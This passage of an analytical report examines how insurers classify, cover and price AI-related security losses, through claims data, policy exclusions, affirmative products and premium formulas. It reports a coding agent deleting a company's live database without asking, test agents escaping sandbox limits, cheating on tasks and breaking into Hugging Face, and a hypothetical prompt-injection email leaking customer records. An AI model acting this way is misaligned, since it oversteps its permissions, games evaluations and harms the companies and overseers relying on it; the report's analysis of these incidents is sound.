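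Neither insurer reports AI losses separately. Chubb describes an employee who uploads personal data to a public chatbot, and criminals who imitate a finance director's voice to obtain a payment. An insurer might record the first as a privacy incident and the second as fraud. Chubb agrees with Swiss Re in its *Risk Management* pages that AI mainly multiplies existing kinds of loss. If a malicious email caused the assistant from the earlier example to forward a contract, the insurer would probably record the claim as a data breach. The lack of an AI category in these reports is therefore weak evidence about how many AI losses there are.

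In the survey that Business Insurance describes, one in five insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those losses were fully insured. The one-in-five figure can't be turned into a loss rate either, because a broker with 200 clients would answer yes even if only one had suffered a loss. Respondents' main worry about AI was errors and hallucinations, so many of the losses may have been unrelated to security.

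### Incident databases and lawsuits

Public databases can include incidents at companies without insurance, but they depend on what the press notices. The AI Incident Database collects reports from volunteers and the media. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news coverage.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD both list an April 2026 case in which a coding agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. A news article filed under the same incident, AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25", although that day was a Saturday. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data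 loss", but PocketOS later got its data back. Anyone using such entries to estimate the cost of AI failures would have to check what happened afterwards in each case.

Lawsuits are better documented, though they contain allegations rather than court findings. Trout and colleagues found 173 cases filed from 2023 to 2025 that involved generative or frontier AI, out of 411 distinct cases in a George Washington University database. They also cite a count of about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% from 2024. The totals depend heavily on which suits count as AI suits, and both include disputes unrelated to security, such as the copyright and defamation cases in the university's database.

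### Incidents per unit of use

A growing number of incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous or only that people use it more. To separate the two, Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's disclosures about user notices, content moderation and child-safety reports
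- Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and child-safety reports
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI

Their usage index is the average of five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed by models, and business spending on access to models. Each series is measured relative to its 2023 level where data exist. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

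By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times, which is growth of roughly 100% and 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two of the series. In the exception, the incident index included only the AI companies' own disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

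Trout and colleagues nevertheless call the index fragile. It has only three yearly data points, and it combines harm that happened, misuse that companies prevented and harm that plaintiffs allege. AI companies that look harder for misuse find more of it, which inflates the incident count, while businesses hide embarrassing failures, which lowers it. Leaving out one data series doesn't solve this problem if the remaining series also measure the wrong thing. The researchers found that the ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025.

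The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, carried out the analysis. It sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in persuading readers that AI is risky enough to need insurance and safe enough for insurers to cover. The company describes its methods in enough detail for others to check them, but very little of what the index counts is a security loss, so the index is weak evidence about how often an agent leaks a contract or deletes a database.

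Even if incidents per use really are falling, an insurer could pay more claims every year, because a policy usually covers a company for a year, however many messages its agents handle. If use per company grows faster than incidents per use fall, claims per policy rise. In the index, total incidents still almost quadrupled in two years.

Even if incidents per unit of use fell by 80%, a fivefold rise in the average loss would leave the expected cost per unit of use unchanged. Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing. They contrast a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that false statements by Google's AI search cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They also expect some of the lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots to settle for millions. These cases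 suggest that the largest losses are growing, but a few prominent examples can't establish a trend, and none of them is a security loss. Two incidents from 2026 show more directly what an AI system can do to a company's data and computers when no criminal is involved.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, mainly for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

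The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with credentials. Without asking for help, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and found an access token with permission to do so. The volume turned out to hold the live data, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

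TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, and its API required no confirmation. The token also worked outside the testing environment. In Tom's Hardware, Railway explains that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. A token with narrower permissions or a backup stored elsewhere would have made the loss much smaller.

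The outage lasted about 30 hours. Rental companies that depended on the software lost access to their records, and PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and rebuild what it could by hand. Railway then recovered the data from its own snapshot. PocketOS and its customers lost mostly working time, though the rental companies could still have brought claims over the disruption.

PocketOS was lucky to get its data back. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, another Railway customer had deleted a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee told that customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the help PocketOS had received. Railway's staff replied that the cases were very different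 because Railway's snapshot protected against deletion of the whole volume. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, which should make a repeat of the PocketOS incident less costly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work separately, without access to the internet. Some got around those restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

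*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring system to also check how they had got them.

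The agents were wrong about that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the test made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. OpenAI also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to analyse much of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was withheld except where noted. METR did not check OpenAI's separate report, but the two reports agree on the main facts.

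At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials for other services and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered the public models or datasets on the platform. The company still had to rebuild affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. Its staff used an open-weight model on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, because commercial models would not process the attack material.

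The agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says this did not affect customer data or its products. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also reached Modal Labs, a cloud company. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the number of other services breached at four.

Only part of the cost is known. OpenAI said it had used 3 million hours of processing on specialised chips to investigate. Experts who spoke to Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* valued that at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million a reasonable guess. OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget, in which case it gave up some research instead of spending more money. It also paused some training for two weeks, according to the same article. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical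 transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for a response that included $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, but that figure is not an estimate of damage. Legal costs may follow, although Forlini notes that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company.

The incident would be hard to classify in claims data. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were, so an insurer would have recorded an attack by an unknown outsider. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. For OpenAI, the same event was a failure of its own system, with no outside attacker.

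Similar incidents also seem to go unnoticed. An internal team at OpenAI had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. After the break-in became public, Anthropic searched its own records and, according to Forlini, found three unrelated cases in which its AI had done the same kind of thing. If other developers searched as carefully, the number of known incidents would probably rise, even without any worsening in how their agents behaved.

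### Criminals with AI and ordinary cyber claims

AI can also increase losses at companies that don't use it, by making ordinary attacks cheaper. In its 2026 survey, IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, up 56% from the year before. These breaches cost about $1 million more than average, but AI may not be the reason, because most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, most often in finance and energy, and breaches at financial firms cost $6.3 million on average.

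So far, criminals' greater use of AI has not produced a similar rise in claims. Coalition recorded only 3% more claims per policyholder in 2025. Claims for hacked email accounts became 15% more frequent, while those for fraudulent transfers became 18% less frequent. Criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and companies have become better at limiting damage. But both sets of figures end before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

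Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic at first restricted access so that defenders could fix their software. Attackers already rely heavily on software flaws. *What's Old Is New Again*, by the insurer Coalition, cites a Verizon report which found that 31% of breaches in 2025 began with exploited flaws and that companies' median time to install fixes was nearly two weeks longer than in 2024. If AI finds flaws faster than companies can fix them, insurance claims should become more frequent. Coalition's *After Mythos* calls the model a real turning point but rejects the idea that cyber risk is now uninsurable.

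Insurance claims from even a serious software flaw may take time to arrive. On 21 October 2026, Coalition urged businesses to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. On 2 November it wrote that claims had not yet arrived in large numbers and that it expected them to lag the attacks by weeks. On 6 November it reported that its researchers had found thousands of criminals' AI hacking tools exposed on the open internet.

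Chubb believes that criminals' use of advanced AI is growing almost as fast as consumers' use. Companies that are slow to install updates are probably the most exposed. Their claims for autumn 2026 will not appear in insurers' annual reports until 2027.

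## Which insurance policy pays when an AI system causes a loss?

Insurers have faced a similar problem before. In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya shut down computers at companies around the world. Many victims claimed on their property insurance, because those policies neither explicitly included nor excluded cyber attacks. The industry calls this kind of cover "silent cyber". Currat and colleagues report that about 85% of the insured losses came through property claims, and some property insurers had to pay for a risk they had not meant to cover.

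In 2019 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers do business, required every policy written there to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly. Insurers elsewhere added cyber exclusions to property and liability policies and sold cyber cover separately. Silent cyber shrank but didn't disappear. In a 2022 stress test by the UK's insurance regulator, it made up about 7% of insurers' gross losses in each scenario, much less than in 2019. Bermuda's regulator found that half of the insurance groups there still had some silent cyber exposure.

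### How silent AI differs from silent cyber

A company can now make the same sort of claim for an AI failure, under a policy written without AI in mind. Sources disagree about how often such claims would succeed. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, treats it as generally agreed that today's broad business policies cover AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that claims could end up in dispute when a policy doesn't mention AI. It is safer to rely on the warning, because a general understanding in the market doesn't bind an insurer that receives a large claim. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report which found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in policies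 never designed for autonomous systems.

With silent cyber, the question was usually whether a cyber attack had caused an ordinary loss, such as a factory standing idle. Leung and colleagues consider silent AI harder, because AI can be the cause of a loss, a tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or part of the background. AI is only a tool when a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal money, but it is the failed product when a software firm's chatbot gives a client wrong figures.

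*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, adds that which policy applies usually depends on the type of legal claim, not the technology. Customers whose data leaked would bring a privacy claim, which belongs under a cyber policy. A business client whose software stopped working would bring a claim for faulty service, which belongs under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance. The same AI failure could therefore go to different insurers depending on how the claimants' lawyers describe it.

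Companies that lost silent cyber cover could buy a cyber policy to replace it, but lost AI cover may have no such replacement. Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to building contractors, reviewed state filings and found no standalone product from state-licensed insurers that restores the AI cover contractors are losing (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

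### The wording of the exclusions

General liability insurance pays when outsiders sue a business over injuries, damaged property or certain other harms, such as defamation. Most American insurers build these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy. Carrier Management gives Verisk's description of three of the forms:

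- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of American insurance agents, quotes the definition, which covers any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An AI agent built on a language model easily fits this definition, but it is less clear whether other systems do. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, illustrates insurers' worries with a factory's AI vision system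 that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. If that system only sorts products into good and bad, lawyers could argue over whether it creates "responses".

The words "arising out of" may cause more disputes than the definition. Trades Coverage warns that if a contractor uses AI for one estimate and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to the claim even though AI did only a small part of the work. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, argues that without exclusions an insurer might refuse to cover the customer at all.

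The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, form PC 51380, for E&O, directors and officers (D&O) and fiduciary policies. D&O policies pay for claims against a company's managers, and fiduciary policies pay for claims over the running of employee benefit plans. According to Carrier Management, the form excludes claims over any use or development of AI, not only generative AI, as well as claims over a company's AI policies and procedures or its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A company could therefore lose cover for a lawsuit that accuses its directors of supervising AI badly.

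Leung and colleagues date this filing to late 2025, while Carrier Management indicates only that Berkley introduced the exclusion that year. Leung and colleagues also list a separate Berkley exclusion, for general liability and other policies, that predates ISO's forms, so reports about "Berkley's AI exclusion" can refer to either one. Insurers in London have considered similar wording. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, included an absolute AI exclusion among the topics of a talk to the Lloyd's Market Association.

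### How many insurers have filed exclusions

American insurers generally file new wording with state regulators, so their filings show which exclusions they might use. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by the news outlet The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants, and lists Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most requests. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators it had filed because it expected claims over generative AI to increase.

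Another count gives a much lower approval rate. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports data for 1 January to 21 April from Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurance filings. Regulators had approved just over 41% of filings and disapproved less than 1%. The rest were probably pending, or were in states where an insurer may use a form unless the regulator objects. Regulators had approved more than 97% of the filings on which they had expressly ruled. Both counts suggest that regulators rarely stop these exclusions. When they did, they objected to overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI, the removal of the insurer's duty to defend its customer in court, or conflicts with new state AI laws.

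By 31 July, Trades Coverage had found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. The records covered the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, and 2,369 of them (58%) were in force. Each record concerns one state, so one insurer's form can appear dozens of times.

An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. The Big “I” describes the filing as a "back-pocket tool" because the insurer can save the form for customers it considers risky. Lam didn't know how many insurers had adopted ISO's forms. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked their cover. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini,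 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

These exclusions probably matter less for security losses than you might expect from the number of filings. General liability insurance covers claims that others make against a company, so it wouldn't pay for the company's own investigators, lost sales or damaged data even without an AI exclusion. Companies buy cyber insurance for those costs, and Currat and colleagues found in June 2026 that most cyber policies did not yet exclude AI. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover. The exclusions should matter more to businesses whose AI could injure someone, and to technology firms that rely on E&O insurance when their products fail.

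A cyber policy without an AI exclusion may still not pay for a loss caused by an AI system. Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover quietly by changing a definition or a question on the application form. A buyer who searches the policy only for the words "artificial intelligence" could miss such a change.

### Insurance that names AI

Some insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. They may add it to a cyber policy or sell it separately. The table below uses product details from Leung and colleagues, CSIS, and Gangcuangco's *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement*.

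| Product | What triggers payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure (since 2018) | A model performs worse than its seller guaranteed to customers | Set for each guarantee |
| Armilla AI liability (April 2025) | A claim over a model's error or an agent's failure | $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC AI liability (July 2025) | A claim over an agent's false output, leaked data or infringement of intellectual property | $50 million |
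| Testudo AI liability (January 2026) | A liability claim over AI errors, such as false output | Set in each policy |
| Coalition endorsement | AI causes a security failure or data breach, or someone uses a deepfake to request a payment | Set in the cyber policy |
| AXA XL endorsement (October 2024) | A loss from generative AI that the endorsement names | Set in the cyber policy |
| CFC wording (June 2026) | An AI loss of a kind that one of seven CFC products already covers | Set in each product |

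Two companies with "AI insurance" may be covered for very different events. With Munich Re's aiSure, a software firm might promise customers that its fraud detector will catch a certain share of frauds. If it catches fewer, the firm owes them compensation and Munich Re bears the cost. This helps with a model that gradually gets worse, but a company that merely uses an AI assistant has usually given no such guarantee. Coalition's endorsement would suit that company better because, according to InsurTech Insights, it adds "AI security events", in which AI causes a computer system's security to fail.

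CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI cover at $25–50 million per customer, and the possible cost of AI litigation in the billions. Some companies set up their own insurer, called a captive, to cover losses that their other policies exclude. Fenwick suggests this for risks such as errors by algorithms, which insurers find hard to model. The company still bears the loss, but it can set money aside in advance.

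An endorsement may also set a low sub-limit for AI claims. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of $5 million of cover that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. In the earlier example of a $2 million breach, such a sub-limit would cut the insurer's payment from $1.9 million to $500,000, leaving the company to pay the other $1.5 million. A company can therefore be worse off with an endorsement that names AI than with a silent policy under which the insurer would have accepted the claim. Fenwick sees a similar danger in endorsements that list the AI losses they cover, because an insurer may treat any unlisted loss as excluded.

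### A study of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, as they stood in May 2026, to see which AI risks the insurance market covers. The threats include prompt injection, poisoned data and models whose performance declines. Fourteen of the products expressly cover some AI losses, six are older types such as cyber and D&O insurance, and six are exclusions. Three people independently gave each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes and settled disagreements by discussion. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, but people made the final decisions.

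| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent | Neither clearly covered nor excluded | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | The wording expressly excludes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

Without the last row, 52.7% of the remaining 461 combinations are affirmative. This figure doesn't measure the share of AI losses that insurers would pay, because the coders rarely had access to the contracts that customers sign and relied largely on product pages and press releases. If a product page mentioned "hallucination", they coded the threat as affirmative, even though the contract might contain a condition or exclusion that rules out most hallucination claims. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative count an upper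 bound, and expect a study of actual policies to find substantially less cover.

The coders applied a stricter test to exclusions. They counted only three of the 55 threats as excluded by ISO's forms, because the published wording directly captures only those three. They acknowledge that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. They counted 39 as excluded by Berkley's PC 51380. The rules for coding coverage and exclusions may both make the market look more generous than it is.

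The 52.7% also depends on which products were chosen. Fourteen of the 26 were designed to cover AI, though most companies have never bought such a product. Even if all 243 affirmative codes belong to those 14, each covers an average of only about 17 of the 55 threats. AIUC's policy has the most, with 44, followed by Coalition's endorsement with 41. Munich Re's aiSure has 12. But these numbers count the threats mentioned in a product's publicity, and a narrow product with a clear trigger may be more dependable than a broad one.

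The study is more useful for finding gaps in coverage. No product expressly covers "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval, and several exclude it. A companion paper compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover the gradual decline of a model's performance, which appeared in none of the incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent type of incident. Gradual decline rarely makes the news, so its absence doesn't prove that such losses are rare. Still, insurers don't seem to have based their coverage on how often each type of incident happens.

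### A malicious email

Suppose an outsider sends a company's AI email assistant a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with a file of customer records. The company pays investigators and notifies its customers, and some of them sue. Several of the company's insurance policies might apply.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Investigation, notices, legal defence and customers' claims | The definition of a security failure, or a low sub-limit for AI |
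| Technology E&O | Claims by business clients, if the company provided the assistant to them as a service | AI exclusions; no use to a company that only uses the assistant itself |
| General liability | Possibly some customers' privacy claims | Exclusions for data breaches and generative AI |
| D&O | Claims that directors supervised the assistant badly or misled investors | Broad AI exclusions such as Berkley's |
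| Crime | Probably nothing, because the outsider took no money | The type of loss |
| Standalone AI liability | Claims over the assistant's failure, including leaked data | Few companies have bought it |

The cyber policy is the most likely to pay. Payment may depend on whether an outsider gained "unauthorized access" to a computer system, a phrase that many cyber policies use to define a security failure. Leung and colleagues give prompt injection as an example of a threat that might not count as unauthorized access.

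The insurer could argue that nobody broke in. The mail server accepts messages from anyone, and the assistant used its own valid credentials and had permission to read the records and send email. The company could reply that it had allowed the assistant to answer suppliers but had never allowed the outsider to control it, and that the outsider used it to obtain records they had no right to see. The company's argument seems stronger because it is based on who controlled the system, not just whose password was used. But a court would start with the policy's own definition, and definitions vary between policies.

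The company may not need to win this argument, because cyber policies commonly include privacy liability, and a privacy incident doesn't have to involve a security breach. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* treats a chatbot's leak of personal information as a cyber or privacy incident, just like a leak by any other software. The customers' lawsuits are therefore easier to claim for than a loss that is covered only if there was a security failure, as business interruption is in some policies.

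Under Coalition's endorsement, the company would no longer have to argue that AI can cause a security failure or data breach, but it would still have to show that one occurred. Leung and colleagues expect prompt injection to remain covered mainly by cyber insurance, which has already expanded to include ransomware and other new attacks. They expect AI policies to supplement it for losses such as model errors.

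If the company has both kinds of policy, the insurers may disagree about which should pay first and how much each owes. If it has neither, its general liability policy is a poor substitute, particularly with CG 40 47 attached. The customers' privacy claims would arise from the actions of a generative AI system, so the insurer would have a strong reason to refuse them.

If the hidden instructions made the assistant pay a false invoice, the company would instead claim on its crime policy, or on any cover for payment fraud in its cyber policy. These are often written for cases in which a criminal deceived an employee. According to Leung and colleagues, it is also unsettled whether AI-generated content counts as the "direct" communication that some crime policies require. Even cover for deepfakes may pay for the response to a fake video but not for the stolen money.

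### The same leak without an attacker

Now suppose there is no malicious email. The clerk asks the assistant to send a supplier last month's orders, and it attaches the whole customer file by mistake. The supplier did not try to get the records, and the assistant had permission to do everything it did, so a claim for unauthorized access would probably fail.

The privacy part of the policy might still apply. The agent's mistake is much the same as that of an employee who attaches the wrong file, and Currat and colleagues list human error among the risks that cyber policies commonly cover. An insurer might object that an agent's mistake isn't human error. That objection would be weak if the policy defines a privacy incident by what happened to the data, but stronger if it requires a mistake by an employee.

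Deleted data is harder to claim for under a cyber policy, because nothing has leaked. Salangsang gives the deletion of PocketOS's database as an example of a loss that may not trigger a cyber policy, since such policies assume an intruder. However, some also cover system failures. A cyber policy on the British Kendo Association's website, Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), has separate limits of £500,000 each for business interruption from a "Security Breach" and from a "System Failure". A company with similar cover could try to claim its lost income as a system failure without having to find an attacker, but it would still have to show that a deletion by its own agent met the policy's definition of a system failure.

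Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a case between a mistake and an attack. A company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one of them, moves through other systems and exposes sensitive data. The agent began with permission, but the company may never have meant to give it access to those other systems. The company could call this unauthorized access, although the intruder would be its own software. Insurers also have to decide whether an AI agent can count as an attacker under definitions written for people.

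In an August 2026 Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, MSIG USA's head of cyber for North America said insurers would need to keep reviewing their policy language as AI becomes able to attack on its own. QBE was adding protection for some new AI risks. Its global head of cyber said that if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses still belong under a cyber policy. That reading would help the company in the malicious email case, but it leaves open whether a cyber policy covers a loss that an agent causes without a conventional incident.

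Beazley said that its customers wanted AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new cover. In September it introduced what Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) calls a "clarifying endorsement". Beazley says the wording expressly addresses AI events within its existing cover. This should reduce disputes over whether a claim can be refused because AI was involved. But an endorsement that only clarifies existing cover may do little for a loss that does not meet the policy's trigger.

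Most insurers were clarifying their cyber policies rather than adding exclusions, but some executives said that parts of the industry were discussing narrower cover. One proposal concerns an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, such as a purchasing agent that is authorized to order stock and orders far too much. Some insurers may decide that this isn't a cyber loss, which seems reasonable, since no data leaked and no system failed. The company would then need AI liability or E&O insurance for any claims by others, and might have to bear its own loss.

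Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of Armilla, agrees that cyber policies will cover some losses caused by agents. He thinks the cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of credentials. Armilla sells insurance for agent failures, so it benefits from doubts about cyber policies, but the policies' wording supports his distinction.

Courts have not yet settled much of this. McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Carrier Management, knows of no leading case on how to read the new AI exclusions. Salangsang notes that it took about a decade of claims to settle the meaning of early cyber policies. Meanwhile, before renewing a policy, a company can ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy pays when the company's own AI agent uses valid credentials to leak or delete data.

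## How do insurers price the security risk of an AI system?

An insurer has to set the price of a policy before it knows whether anything will go wrong. It usually starts by multiplying the expected frequency of claims by their severity, or average cost, as in the earlier calculation of about $1,800 per Coalition policyholder. That amount covers only the expected claims, so the insurer adds something for staff, profit and unusually bad years.

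Bad years matter because two policies with the same average cost can carry very different risks. One might cost the insurer $10,000 every year, and another $1 million once a century. To sell the riskier policy, the insurer has to keep enough money available to pay $1 million at any time, and its investors expect a return on that money.

### A premium formula

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price cover for AI agents with a formula that charges separately for bad years:

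premium = (1 + θ) × expected payout + λ × CVaR95

- The expected payout is the average amount the insurer pays per year, after the deductible and the limit.
- θ (theta) is a markup for expenses and profit. A θ of 0.3 adds 30%.
- CVaR95, short for conditional value at risk, is the average payout in the worst 5% of years.
- λ (lambda) is the fraction of CVaR95 that the insurer adds to the premium, mainly to pay for the money it holds against bad years.

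In an invented example, the company with the email assistant has a 4% chance of a claim each year and buys a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $2 million limit.

| | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 90% | 10% |
| Loss to the company | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Loss after the deductible | $150,000 | $4,950,000 |
| Insurer's payout, up to the limit | $150,000 | $2,000,000 |

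The average claim costs the insurer $335,000, which is 90% of $150,000 plus 10% of $2 million. With a 4% chance of a claim, the expected payout is $13,400 a year.

CVaR95 is the average payout in the worst five of 100 typical years. Four of the 100 years have a claim, so the worst five are those four and one year without a claim, and their average payout is $268,000. If θ is 0.3 and λ is 0.05, the premium is $17,420 plus $13,400, or $30,820.

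If the company halves the chance of a claim to 2%, perhaps by having a person approve outgoing messages, both parts of the premium halve and it pays $15,410. The premium is exactly proportional to the chance of a claim only while that chance is 5% or less. At 8%, all of the worst 5% of years have a claim, so the premium is $57,140, a little less than double the original.

The larger loss accounts for only a tenth of claims but about 60% of the expected payout. Raising the limit to $5 million would increase the premium to $57,960. With the limit still at $2 million, the right premium would be $47,840 if large losses made up 20% of claims instead of 10%. The price therefore depends heavily on large losses, which the insurer rarely sees.

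### Why the numbers are hard to estimate

An insurer with 1,000 policyholders like this one would expect 40 claims a year, only four of them large. It could easily have two or six large claims by chance, so a single year's results would be weak evidence of the true rate. No insurer has published claims data for such a group of AI users.

Ordinary cyber insurance has a milder version of this problem. Currat and colleagues note that companies underreport incidents, sometimes discover them months late, and define them differently. It is unclear whether this makes cyber insurance too cheap or too expensive. Some insurers may charge extra because they are unsure of the risk, while others may charge too little because a truly widespread cyber disaster has never happened.

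Severity is easier to estimate than frequency. Trout and colleagues point out that a data breach costs about the same whether an AI system or an employee caused it, so insurers can use figures from past claims. Insurers have also priced new technologies successfully with very little data. Early nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, which later proved roughly right. A government report from the same period had estimated one per 20,000 years. But a reactor changes slowly and its insurer can inspect it, whereas a company can change its AI agent's model or permissions in an afternoon.

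The risk can therefore change a lot within a one-year policy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that coding agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which would make it eight times as long by the end of the year. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the company in the example uses its assistant four times as much from July onwards, and the chance of a claim rises in proportion, that chance is 2% for the first half of the year and 8% for the second. The expected payout then rises to $33,500, more than the $30,820 the insurer collected in January.

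Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers collected little data on AI use when they sold policies. According to Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. These two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

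This lack of information invites adverse selection. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report from the Geneva Association, a group of insurance chief executives, describes a survey of 600 people involved in buying business insurance. Demand for insurance was higher among companies that used generative AI often or had already had a severe failure with it, even after accounting for company size, country and industry. An insurer can ask about past failures, but would find it harder to check whether the applicant has fixed the cause.

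### Berliner's tests of insurability

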